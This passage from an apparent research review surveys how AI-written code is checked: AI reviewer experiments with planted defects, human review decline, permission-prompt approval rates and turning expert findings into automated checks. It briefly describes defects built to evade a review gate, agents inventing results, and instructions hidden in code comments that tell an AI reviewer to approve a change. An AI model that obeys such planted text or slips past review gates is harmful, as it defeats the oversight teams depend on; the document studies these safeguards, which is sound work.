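| Facts and conventions | Which sign a physics group uses | Yes |
| Plausible magnitudes | Roughly how far a loaded beam should bend | Usually, as a range for each type of problem |
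| Trusted reference results | A physicist's own program for the same measurement | Only for problems that somebody has already solved |
| Unwritten rules | The shop never discounts gift cards | Yes, once somebody realises that the rule needs stating |
| Choices between competing aims | Whether to protect the margin or spend less | Only for conflicts that somebody has foreseen |

**Facts and conventions** are the easiest to turn into a check, but writing them down isn't enough. LQCDMaster's notes already covered physics conventions, and three results still had the opposite sign from the reference. Either sign is valid on its own, but combining the result with another group's numbers causes errors if the conventions differ. The check therefore has to use the convention of the people who will combine them.

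**Checks for plausible magnitudes** are simple and catch large errors. GPT-5.6 Luna's untested edit produced a negative value for accumulated plastic strain, a measure of permanent deformation that starts at zero and can never decrease. A program can reject every negative value without knowing the correct one. As with the warehouse temperatures, though, these checks miss small errors, and each range suits only one kind of problem. Even setting a test's tolerance requires knowing what magnitude to expect. An error of 0.1 mm is negligible if a beam should bend by 5 cm, but not if it should bend by 0.05 mm.

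Comparison with trusted reference results can catch small errors as well as large ones, and Gao and colleagues used it to find failures that had passed every other check. For a new problem, partial substitutes include a second program written independently, a special case with a known exact answer, or a relation such as the one between a molecule's symmetry and the numbering of its atoms. Each can expose an error, but passing them all doesn't prove the result correct. If two independent programs disagree, someone has to find out which one is wrong, or whether they only use different conventions.

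**Unwritten rules** hardly appear in any of these studies. Sun and Hansen removed bug reports that lacked the information needed for a fix. Hamdi and colleagues described the required calculation in detail, and Xu and colleagues supplied the definitions that each task depended on. Rana and Ivanov acknowledge that their instructions are more explicit than many real work requests. These choices are sensible, since it would be unfair to fail an agent for breaking a rule it couldn't have known, but they mean that none of the failure rates measures how often agents go wrong because a rule was never written down. The nearest figure is the roughly 12% of developers' objections that Tang and colleagues traced to ambiguous or incomplete requests.

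**Choices between competing aims** can look like facts once somebody has made them. In the task with the panels, the permitted order costs $3,066, while five panels from the fastest supplier would have cost $1,903. The margin rule makes the company spend $1,163 more now and leaves it with six extra panels. That may be worthwhile if the panels sell within a month, but not if the company is short of cash. The automated check can only enforce the margin rule, not determine whether it suits the company's situation.

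Judging the scoring also takes domain knowledge. Some tasks in ERP-Bench ask for as few suppliers as possible and compare costs only among plans that achieve this. If one supplier would do and an agent uses two, its plan-quality score falls to about 12 out of 100, however much money the second supplier saves. Most purchasing managers would accept a second supplier if it saved enough money, but the scoring formula doesn't account for this.

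### Whether "domain judgement" only means "not yet specified"

A sceptic could object that the failures said to need domain judgement are just those for which nobody has written a check yet. Every example above can be checked automatically once somebody writes down what was wanted. A program can look up the supplier's country, compare the delivery date with the deadline, test the distorted shape or search the basket for gift cards. Forty hours of experts' time was enough to check thousands of business plans.

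The objection holds for most of the recorded failures. In the study by Ivanov and colleagues, the rule often already existed, but no program enforced it. A team that sends all its business logic to an expert for review is probably wasting much of the expert's time on comparisons that a computer could make.

However, benchmarks make the objection look stronger than it is, because automatic scoring can count a failure only if somebody has already specified the right result. Failures that nobody knows how to specify are left out of the statistics.

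A check is also much easier to write after a failure than before it. Once GPT-5.6 Sol's program had failed on a distorted shape, anybody could add a distorted shape to the tests. Before that, somebody had to pick that case out of countless possible shapes, loads and materials. Most of the expertise lies in making that choice, which the objection treats as clerical work.

A written specification can also be wrong, even when the checks agree with it. Rana and Ivanov generate each task's instructions, reference solution and checks from a single set of constraints, so that these can't easily contradict one another. When they ran the checks, all 300 reference solutions got full marks, and an agent that did nothing got zero on all 300 tasks. This shows that the parts are consistent, but as Rana and Ivanov point out, the checks can match the instructions perfectly and still rest on a mistaken picture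 of the business. For example, if the practitioners had forgotten a rule about hazardous goods, the results would have been the same.

A second specification could test the first, but someone would have to check the second too. At some point a person who knows the field has to compare the specification with how the factory or the physics works.

For two of the five kinds of knowledge, there may be nothing to write down yet. If a physicist asks an agent for a quantity that nobody has calculated, no expert knows the right number. The physicist can specify the method and some properties of the answer, and has to judge whether these are enough to trust the result. With competing aims, people may not have a preference until they face the choice. A manager who has never had to choose between a loyal customer and a larger order can't state a rule in advance, and might regret one made up beforehand.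 Rana and Ivanov leave negotiation and managers' tacit judgement out of their benchmark because such work wouldn't fit their method.

The manager's decision becomes a specification, so the next similar case may not need the manager. But businesses keep changing, and new cases arise. When the shop starts selling subscriptions, somebody there will have to decide whether the 10% discount applies to them, because neither the ticket nor the test for gift cards settles it.

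## AI reviewers as a substitute for human judgement

When no test or rule settles whether a change is right, a team can have a second language model review it before it enters the shared code. An AI reviewer can compare the agent's code with the shop's ticket and flag that it discounts each item instead of the basket, even if nobody has worked out what any basket should cost. This is the closest automated check to review by a human colleague, and some researchers argue that it can replace human review.

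### How an AI reviewer works

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) set up a fairly typical reviewer in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* It gets the text of a bug report and a copy of the project with the proposed change applied. It can read any file, run commands and write its own tests, but it can't see messages from the change's author or the hidden tests that determine whether the change is right. They instruct it to fail a change only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters, and to put remarks about style or performance in separate feedback.

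The review ends with a short block that contains "pass" or "fail". A program reads the block, and a harness can then refuse to merge a failed change into the shared code. The block was malformed in 15 of Shen and colleagues' 810 reviews, so a harness also needs a rule for reviews without a usable verdict.

A linter checks code against a pattern, whereas an AI reviewer checks it against a written requirement such as "10% off baskets over £40". Nobody has to work out the expected prices first, but the team loses two advantages of a fixed rule.

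An AI reviewer may not give the same verdict each time it reviews the same change. In an experiment in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (Zhou, 2026), a reviewer accepted a faulty change once and rejected the same change in two later runs. Shen and colleagues repeated 20 reviews and saw no verdict change, but with so few repeats, the true rate of verdict changes could be as high as 16%.

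The other is independence from the author. A model that misreads the ticket when writing the code may misread it again when reviewing. Zhou therefore uses a reviewer model from a different company than the coding model. The reviewer also keeps no memory of earlier submissions, because other researchers had found that AI reviewers are more likely to approve vulnerable code when told it was previously approved.

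### 65 planted defects

Zhou's system analyses X-ray observations of black holes, and its agents write new analysis tools when they need them. Each new tool must first pass a rule-based gate, which runs the tool's tests, looks for missing files and searches the text for 35 phrases that tend to accompany invented results, such as "fake data" and "for now". The tool must then pass an AI reviewer, which reads the instructions for the tool, the new code and the gate's report.

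To measure how well this works, Zhou inserted 65 defects into copies of the toolkit, one at a time, and also submitted 69 control changes without a planted defect. GPT-5.6 Sol was the reviewer:

| Planted defect | Number | Stopped by the gate | Stopped by the reviewer | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented values, with a suspicious phrase | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Invented values, without one | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
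| Wrong result that the tool's test exposes | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong result that the test misses | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Tests that check nothing | 9 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Hidden limit, such as a plausible fixed constant | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Missing test file or tool description | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Defects designed to get past the gate | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| **Total** | **65** | **18** | **46** | **1** |

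The gate stopped 18 of the 65 defects and the reviewer rejected 46 of the remaining 47, so together they stopped 64. Some of the wrong results came from a flipped sign or from confusing degrees with radians. If the tool's test doesn't expose such an error, a fixed rule has nothing to compare the number with, but a reviewer can read the formula. A language model that read the reviewer's stated reasons judged that they named the planted defect in 44 of the 46 rejections.

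The reviewer also rejected 40 of the 69 controls (58%), mostly because it considered their tests incomplete. The gate rejected none. According to Zhou, most of the reviewer's objections identified real weaknesses, so 58% overstates how often it was simply wrong. A team that wants to merge working code would still have to deal with every objection.

Zhou then tried eight models from five providers as the reviewer. They found between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects and rejected between 0 and 40 of the controls. The three GPT models found the most defects but also rejected the most controls, which suggests that the models differ partly in how readily they reject what they review.

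Zhou chose GPT-5.6 Sol as the reviewer because it detected the most defects, but it was also the strictest of the eight candidates. Each rejection, justified or not, uses up one of the coder's five submissions. Three of the ten trials with Claude Sonnet 5 as the coder ended without a tool because the reviewer still objected to the last submission.

### Bugs that had already got through

Planted defects may be easier to find than real ones. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) started from bugs that users reported in open-source Python projects. They traced the lines that developers later repaired to the pull request (a proposed change) that introduced them, and had AI reviewers examine that pull request. The main test has 174 of these cases. Three other models judged whether any of the reviewer's comments identified the known bug.

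The best systems, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, found 33.7% and 33.0% of the bugs, both with extra passes to search for bugs they had missed. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, found 8.1%, although the judges considered 78.0% of its comments useful.

Both figures can be true, because a comment about an unhandled input can be worth reading even if it has nothing to do with the known bug. But asking developers whether they like the reviewer's comments will teach a team very little about what the reviewer misses. Usefulness is also hard to measure. GPT-5.4 rated 97.5% of GPT-5-mini's comments useful, while DeepSeek V4 Flash rated only 41.7% of the same comments useful. When three human experts labelled 60 comments, each pair agreed on between 48% and 75% of them.

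The GPT models in this test are no longer the newest, and they saw only the changed lines with a title and description. Shen and colleagues gave newer models the whole project and the ability to run it. Their 90 changes, all written by agents for the Django web framework, had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. Stronger tests and a recheck of the labels put 55 of them down as wrong and 35 as correct. Each model reviewed every change at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering:

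| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted (low, medium, high effort) | Correct changes rejected (low, medium, high effort) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67%, 47%, 45% | 6%, 6%, 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65%, 60%, 49% | 6%, 9%, 9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78%, 64%, 51% | 6%, 20%, 11% |

More effort helped every model, but even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong changes. Shen and colleagues conclude that no setting is a strong gate. Two of the three authors work for Trust My Bot, whose harness runs an AI reviewer before every push, so the conclusion doesn't obviously serve their interests.

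Across all settings, the AI reviewers accepted a wrong change 290 times. In 111 of those reviews, the feedback described the defect that made the change wrong, so missed defects explain only some of the wrong acceptances.

It may sometimes have been right to do so. Shen and colleagues later had Claude Opus 5.5, one of the three reviewers, compare the failing tests with the bug reports. It judged that the report didn't require the tested behaviour for 32 of the 55 wrong changes. It found a clear requirement for only six, and Opus at medium or high effort had accepted just one of those. Six cases are far too few for a reliable rate, and no person checked the model's judgements. But the results suggest that an AI reviewer does much better when the written request clearly requires the tested behaviour.

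### Reviewers that rewrite the code

Some teams let the reviewer correct the code instead of accepting or rejecting it. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested this on 116 programming-contest problems with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. One model wrote a program. Then either the other model or a fresh run of the same one read the problem and the draft, without running anything, and returned a final version:

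| Writer | Reviewer | Drafts that passed | Final versions that passed | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 (71.6%) | 104 (89.7%) | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 (71.6%) | 98 (84.5%) | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 (91.4%) | 106 (91.4%) | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 (91.4%) | 96 (82.8%) | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own 33 failed drafts, so a model doesn't always repeat its mistakes when it reviews them. (Not all the repairs concerned logic. In one case Claude only removed formatting marks that had prevented the scoring program from reading the draft.)

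When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, it made the results worse. On one problem, it replaced a working method for finding medians with a new one that failed. Xiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 tends to rewrite when it's uncertain, but they didn't measure how often this happens.

Even without that tendency, GPT-5.5's review would probably have caused a small net loss. On its own drafts, GPT-5.5 repaired 64% of the failures and broke 7% of the successes. At the same rates on Claude's drafts, it would have repaired about 6 of the 10 failures and broken about 8 of the 106 successes, for a net loss of one or two programs. The actual net loss was ten, so most of it must have another cause, such as needless rewriting. Still, a reviewer that helps a weak writer can be useless to a strong one just because the strong writer's drafts contain fewer failures to repair and more successes to break.

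The best pairing also did slightly worse than Claude writing alone and cost about twice as much per problem ($0.44 against $0.23). A team free to choose would do better to have the stronger model write the code, at least on short self-contained problems like these.

### Why the detection rates differ so much

Detection rates range from under 10% for the weakest systems in CR-Bench to 98% in Zhou's experiment. Better models can explain only part of the difference.

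The faults differ in how hard they are to find. In Zhou's experiment, the tools' tests missed 15 wrong results. Eleven of these copied errors that an AI reviewer had already objected to in real sessions, so we expect a similar reviewer to find them again. In CR-Bench, by contrast, the projects had merged every faulty change, so whoever approved it had missed the bug. Shen and colleagues kept only wrong changes that had already passed a set of tests.

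The studies also count different things as a detection. Shen and colleagues count any rejection of a wrong change, even for an unrelated reason, while Pereira and colleagues require a comment about the known bug. If we count only rejections that named the defect, Shen and colleagues' reviewers found 16% to 40% of the wrong changes, depending on the model and effort. This range is much closer to the one-third detection rate in CR-Bench.

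An AI reviewer's results also depend on its instructions. Zhou's reviewer had to judge whether a tool's tests were adequate, and because almost any test suite has gaps, it could easily find a reason to reject. Shen and colleagues let their reviewer decide whether a defect mattered. Instructions like Zhou's produce more detections and more false alarms than instructions that leave this decision to the reviewer.

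A team therefore can't use a detection rate from one of these studies to predict how well an AI reviewer would do on its own code. It would get a better estimate by testing the reviewer on a mix of the team's past bugs and sound changes, then counting the bugs missed and the sound changes wrongly flagged.

### What happens to 200 changes

Suppose a coding agent produces 200 changes, 30 of them faulty, and an AI reviewer flags a third of the faulty changes and 10% of the sound ones. The reviewer flags 27 changes, of which only 10 are faulty, and the 173 it accepts include the other 20 faulty ones.

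The same calculation with the error rates from two of the experiments gives very different results:

| Reviewer | Flags that are right | Faulty changes among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | No flags | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| Finds a third, with 10% false alarms | 10 of 27 (37%) | 20 of 173 (12%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort, as in Shen and colleagues' study | 16 of 26 (62%) | 14 of 174 (8%) |
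| GPT-5.6 Sol, as in Zhou's experiment | 29 of 128 (23%) | 1 of 72 (1%) |

The rows can't be ranked because the rates come from different faults, but they show the choice a team would face. Changes accepted by the reviewer that finds a third of the faults are only a little safer than unreviewed ones, so a developer who stops reading them because they have "passed review" may be worse off than before. Nearly all the changes the strict reviewer accepts are sound, but someone or something has to respond to its 99 false alarms.

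The strict reviewer saves little work if a person has to respond to its flags. Zhou sends them back to the coding agent instead, which takes much less effort. But an agent may damage working code trying to satisfy an unfounded objection, as GPT-5.5 did with Claude's drafts, so it needs a way to dispute the objection. In Zhou's system, another agent can dispute it, and the reviewer then reconsiders the same code.

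### The case for ending human review

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that teams should stop requiring a person to approve every change. The paper presents no new data, and its argument has three parts:

- People review code to find defects, enforce standards, spread knowledge and keep the team aware of what is changing. Agents can now do all of this faster and more cheaply.
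- Having agents write code and people review it won't last. Agents write faster than people can read, so reviewers end up approving whatever looks plausible and passes its tests.
- Human review takes 10–15% of developers' time at large organisations and delays changes by hours or days, while the number of defects that only a person would find keeps shrinking.

The argument about cost is hard to dispute. In Shen and colleagues' study, reviews cost between 0.2 and 12 cents on average, and the median review took a minute or less. The argument about volume is also strong, and it gets stronger as agents write more code.

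The claim about finding defects has much weaker support. Monperrus relies partly on SWE-bench, where agents solve more than 80% of the tasks. That score measures how often an agent writes a fix that passes the tests, not how often it notices that someone else's fix is wrong. The tests are also lenient, since maintainers in METR's study rejected about half of the changes that passed. In the experiments that tested AI reviewers on real or agent-written faults, the reviewers missed a large share of them.

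These experiments don't show that people do better than AI reviewers, because none of them had people review the same changes. The bugs in CR-Bench had also got past the people who merged them. Pereira and colleagues recommend using AI reviewers to assist people rather than to decide what to merge, but their results can't show that people would catch the other two thirds.

Monperrus also describes agent reviews as deterministic, but Zhou's changing verdicts contradict this. To catch defects that one reviewer misses, Monperrus proposes running several and requiring all of them to approve. Shen and colleagues' data allow a rough test of this. Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the 55 wrong changes, Haiku at high effort rejected 27, and at least one of them rejected 34 (62%). If their misses had been independent, we would expect about 42. A second reviewer therefore helps, but much less than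 an independent one would, because the two tend to miss the same changes. Both models come from one company, and reviewers from different companies may share fewer misses.

Someone can also hide an instruction in a comment or other text in the code that tells an AI reviewer to approve the change. Linters don't have this weakness. Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has a complete defence against it. It matters most for projects that accept changes from strangers.

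### What isn't in the repository

Monperrus would still have people decide on high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code, and changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. The first three are fairly easy to recognise from the files a change touches. The last is much harder, because somebody has to realise that a requirement is missing before they can send the change to a person.

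None of the detection rates above measures how often reviewers miss such requirements. Pereira and colleagues tried to filter out bugs that depend on outside context, and Zhou's reviewer judged each tool against its written instructions.

Sometimes the missing knowledge has been published. In one of Zhou's analyses, the agents found a strong correlation between the polarisation of X-rays and their "hardness", roughly the share of high-energy rays. Two of the observations contributing to the correlation were of an object behind a lot of absorbing gas, which makes it appear harder than it is. The agents didn't recognise the problem. In a related system that analysed the same observations, a reviewing agent did raise the possibility that mixing different objects had distorted the result. A model can learn this kind of thing in training, but a team can't rely on it to apply the knowledge.

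The shop's rule against discounting gift cards isn't published anywhere. Unlike a type checker, an AI reviewer may still infer that such a rule might exist, because many shops have one and the model's training data probably described some of them. But if the reviewer can answer only "pass" or "fail", it has to guess. Passing the change would let the shop discount gift cards, while failing every discount that doesn't mention gift cards would block correct code at shops that do discount them.

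A third verdict, which sends a question to a person, suits this case better. Monperrus likewise wants reviewers to report uncertainty. This works only if the ticket or the code contains some reason for doubt. Nothing in either would suggest, for instance, that the shop's owner has promised one large customer last year's prices until March.

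## What human reviewers catch, miss and cost

The shop's owner knows about the promise to the large customer, which an AI reviewer has no reason to suspect. But the owner can use that knowledge to prevent a mistake only if they see the affected price before the change goes live and look closely enough to notice the problem. Agents produce so many changes that people often do neither.

### What supervising an agent involves

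Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers use coding agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then had them draw diagrams of how they supervise. The researchers derived seven stages:

| Stage | What the developer does | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Writes down the goal, the limits and what counts as success | Asks for 10% off baskets over £40 and no changes to delivery charges |
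| Monitor | Watches the agent's commands and edits | Notices that the agent has opened the delivery code |
| Wait | Does something else | Starts a second agent on another ticket |
| Review | Compares the finished work with what they wanted | Tries a basket with two £30 items |
| Teach | Tells the agent what to correct | Explains that the discount applies to the whole basket |
| Manual fix | Corrects the code without the agent | Changes one line |
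| Update assets | Records the lesson for later tasks | Adds the gift-card rule to the instruction file |

Developers review the result again after every correction, so they may go through several rounds. One participant said a plan can't capture everything they intend, and they see the gaps only when they review the result. Review can therefore bring out knowledge nobody thought to write down. For example, a manager who forgot to mention gift cards in the ticket may remember them after seeing one discounted.

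For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, including 12 from Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers did much of their supervision before the agent started, by setting permissions, writing instructions and agreeing on a plan. They rarely watched the agent work, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

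They talked most about reviewing the finished code, which they found laborious. They understood the agent's code less well than their own. After each correction, they also felt they had to read everything again, in case the agent had changed something else. To save time, they took four shortcuts:

- They read the agent's plan and assumed that the code followed it. But an agent can write a correct plan and then apply the discount to each item.
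- They took passing tests as proof that the code was right, although some pointed out that this depends on the quality of the tests.
- They skimmed summaries, file names and function signatures. The correct and faulty versions of `basket_price` have the same signature.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he or she hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it looked fine.

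The last shortcut is the most worrying, because developers relied on the agent most where they were least able to notice a mistake.

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 people who use coding agents, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Thirteen were worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 about losing their own understanding of the code. Eleven wanted the agent to check in with them at key milestones, and two only when something risky or unexpected happened. With only 21 respondents, the true share worried about subtle bugs could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, even if the sample were random. The survey also didn't measure how often such bugs pass review.

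### Approving commands one at a time

In its original default mode, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of these prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are careless. If 98 of every 100 commands are safe, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of all commands. To measure reviewers' attention, somebody has to insert commands that a careful person would refuse.

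Anthropic had a research vendor study whether 1,053 paid testers would refuse a dangerous command. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the prompt appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

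The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so developers on a real project might be more careful. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing most of these prompts with an automated check. The decline over a session could partly reflect differences between people, since testers who approve without reading also answer more prompts. But even at the early rate of 17%, testers missed about five in six dangerous commands.

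Users responded very differently to plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presented for approval. Some users may just have changed their minds or wanted a small improvement, so this figure isn't a detection rate. Still, a plan is easier to judge than a shell command because it describes in ordinary language what the agent will do. It also usually comes at a natural milestone, which is when many developers in Shukla and colleagues' survey wanted to be consulted.

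Many users have also turned off some or all permission prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses them. A team that relies on human approval should therefore check that its developers still see the prompts, and should reserve prompts for a few important actions, such as deployments and deletions.

### Twice as many changes per developer

Reviewing whole changes takes more time than approving commands, and the number of changes is growing quickly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged changes per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

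The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total volume grew by a factor of 3.1, partly because it had more developers, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many changes to review. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Combining these percentages with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 changes the company used to produce:

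| | Before | In spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed the change and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| **Total** | **100** | **310** |

The number of changes that people commented on grew roughly in line with the number of reviewers, but the number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. The share of all changes covered by AI reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%, though the experiments described earlier suggest that they miss many faults.

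Some of the 146 approvals without a comment may have followed a careful reading, so we can't count them all as rubber stamps. Reviewers also treated AI-written changes at least as carefully as others. He et al. compared changes by the same author in the same month, controlling for size. Changes labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. The company kept up by letting more changes through without human review, rather than by reviewing them faster.

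This was one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, so its growth in volume may be unusual. But other data also suggest that code is getting less review. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, reports that 79.0% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers wrote about half as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024. The decline also appeared in changes with no trace of AI use, so a growing workload may reduce the attention every change gets.

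### What a flat revert rate shows

While human review declined at the company, the share of changes that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, stayed about the same or fell slightly. The share of proposed changes that developers merged went from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. These figures might suggest that the missing reviews hadn't been catching much.

The revert rate is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If the company had merged many obviously broken changes, developers would probably have reverted a lot of them. He et al. also looked for bug fixes soon after an AI-written change and found that these were no more common than new features.

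But developers revert a change only after somebody notices the fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. If the shop discounts gift cards for six months and nobody notices, the revert rate stays at zero. It probably stays at zero even if somebody notices, because a developer can add the missing exception without reverting the change.

The number of failures can also grow while their share of changes stays steady. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer grew 1.4 times while total changes per developer grew 1.8 times. Suppose a team used to make 20 reverts in 1,000 changes. It would now make 28 in 1,800, so its revert rate would fall from 2.0% to 1.6%, but it would have eight more failures to deal with. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, but the data don't show whether they repaired old faults or new ones.

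The merge rate says even less about quality, because the reviews that determine what gets merged had themselves changed.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) uses a more direct measure, tracing bugs back to the changes that introduced them. It generally found no significant difference between agents' changes and people's. This method includes bugs that developers fixed without a revert, but it still leaves out those nobody has found.

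### A person needs something to observe

Someone who can't read code can still review what a program visibly does. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a woman without formal training in software engineering who used coding agents to build and run software for a healthcare practice. The software handles scheduling and payroll and helps staff write notes. She approved the approach to each feature, a separate agent reviewed the code, and she then tried the result on a staging system, a private copy of the software for testing changes. Nothing reached the live system without her approval.

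This worked well for pages and workflows, because she could use them and judge whether they did what she wanted. But she couldn't see whether a backup was usable or whether an audit had finished. For these, she depended on evidence that the software itself produced, and some of it was misleading:

| What she needed to know | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Whether a usable backup existed | Several monitors checked only that intermediate steps had happened |
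| Whether an audit had run | One audit stopped running without reporting a failure |
| How many checks were passing | A report left out checks that had produced no result |
| Whether a long task was stuck | A monitor mistook normal work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the service |

The third problem, which is easy to overlook, is that the pass rate can leave out checks that have silently stopped running. If 12 of 100 checks stop running and 86 of the other 88 pass, the reported pass rate is 98%, although only 86% of the checks are known to have passed.

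Knowing more about healthcare wouldn't have helped the reviewer find any of these faults, because she had nothing to apply that knowledge to. People with domain knowledge can review a hidden property only after someone has turned it into something they can recognise. For example, if an agent restored a backup to an empty system, she could open yesterday's appointments and check whether they were all there.

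She took a similar precaution with tests. Before trusting a passing test, she had the agents recreate the failure it was meant to catch and confirmed that the test then failed. Ferris and Bonilla also compared her checks with four public lists of security requirements and risks, and found that they covered 69 of 84 items. This count shows the range of topics covered but doesn't establish whether the software was secure.

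This is a single case, and Ferris and Bonilla don't claim that the workflow reduced the number of defects. A trained engineer would also have relied on monitors to track backups, but would probably have known to test a backup by restoring it.

### Programmers and domain experts

A programmer reviewing the shop's code can see that the discount applies to each item, but has no reason to question the discount on gift cards. A shop manager who can't read code could find both faults on a staging system if they tried the right baskets. Programmers and domain experts might therefore catch different faults, but we found no experiment that gave both groups the same faulty programs and compared how many faults each found. We don't know how large the difference is, or even whether one group does better overall.

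*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) tested whether marketing and sales professionals, working without a programmer, could find errors in an AI's analysis of marketing data by reading plain-language explanations of it. They couldn't do so reliably, even after repeated warnings that the AI often makes mistakes. Dividing the explanations into clear steps and listing alternatives for each decision helped somewhat. Knowledge of marketing therefore wasn't enough, though the study doesn't show whether programmers would have found more errors.

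Many scientists have at least some of both kinds of knowledge. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) collected their accounts of using AI to write code. Running the code was the most common check, mentioned in 52.8% of the accounts. Only 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned review by another person. The methods differed little between experienced and inexperienced programmers.

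Running an analysis shows that the code works, but not that the analysis is appropriate. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) points out that biologists may also have to check the results against tissue images and their knowledge of the specimen. It also describes an earlier experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. They gave more weight to a wrong AI estimate if it agreed with their own initial error. Expertise is therefore a weaker safeguard when the expert and the AI make the same mistake, much as a test is when it and the code are based on the same misreading.

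An experiment could plant coding errors and business errors in the same set of changes, add some sound changes to measure false alarms, and have programmers, domain experts and mixed pairs review them all. The researchers would first have to agree on which changes are sound, which is hard. Maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human-written changes their own projects had already accepted.

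## Turning an expert's judgement into a check

A reviewer who finds a fault usually has it corrected and moves on, so the agent may repeat the mistake in its next change. With some extra work, the team can keep what the reviewer knew. Suppose the shop's manager tries a basket on the staging system and sees 10% come off a gift card. Turning that observation into a check takes six steps:

1. The manager notices the wrong price.
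2. A developer decides whether the mistake is a one-off or likely to come back.
3. The two of them state the rule, including where it applies and any exceptions.
4. The developer chooses how to check it.
5. The developer tries the check on cases with known answers.
6. Some months later, somebody finds out whether the team still needs it.

### One mistake or a pattern

*Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) describes an engineer who worked this way for 12 weeks. He is a software engineering professor and one of the paper's authors, and he used Claude to build a system that makes slides and other documents accessible to people with disabilities. The agents wrote 420,000 lines of production code, and he read almost none of it. Instead, he studied the failures and kept 88 field notes on what went wrong and what he changed.

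He decided whether each failure was local or structural. An agent can fix a local defect. A structural failure means that the project lacks some rule or boundary, so agents will keep making the same type of mistake. He dealt with these failures by adding a control to detect the mistake or by changing the architecture so that agents could no longer make it. Of the 88 notes, 35 concern controls and 20 concern architecture.

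At the shop, a test that checks whether gift cards stay at full price would be a control. The architectural solution would keep gift cards in a separate list that the discount function never receives, so an agent would have to restructure the code before it could discount one.

In one of the engineer's structural failures, components kept using parts of each other that they shouldn't. At first, he had other agents audit the code for this, but the project grew too large for a model's context, and the audits became expensive and inconsistent. He then wrote a catalogue that lists each component's files, its boundary and the checks that apply to it. Ordinary programs could compare the code against this catalogue, and they gradually replaced the auditing agents.

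In another case, agents broke rules that nobody had told them about, then spent time and tokens on repairs. The rules were scattered around the project, so the engineer added a tool that finds the rules for the files an agent is about to edit and puts only those in the agent's instructions.

By the end, the project had 577 analyses of its own. Together with the tests, documentation and agent tools, they came to 1.16 million lines, about 2.75 times as much as the production code. Frequent failures often needed several defences. Problems in how agents hand work to each other had the most, with 14.

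The engineer still set the goals and acceptance criteria, decided on the architecture and releases, and judged which failures were structural. Claude didn't propose structural remedies at first, but began to suggest plausible ones once the project contained many examples. The engineer also had the authority to change anything in the project. Davis and colleagues expect the same failures to persist in companies where the person who notices them can only request a local fix.

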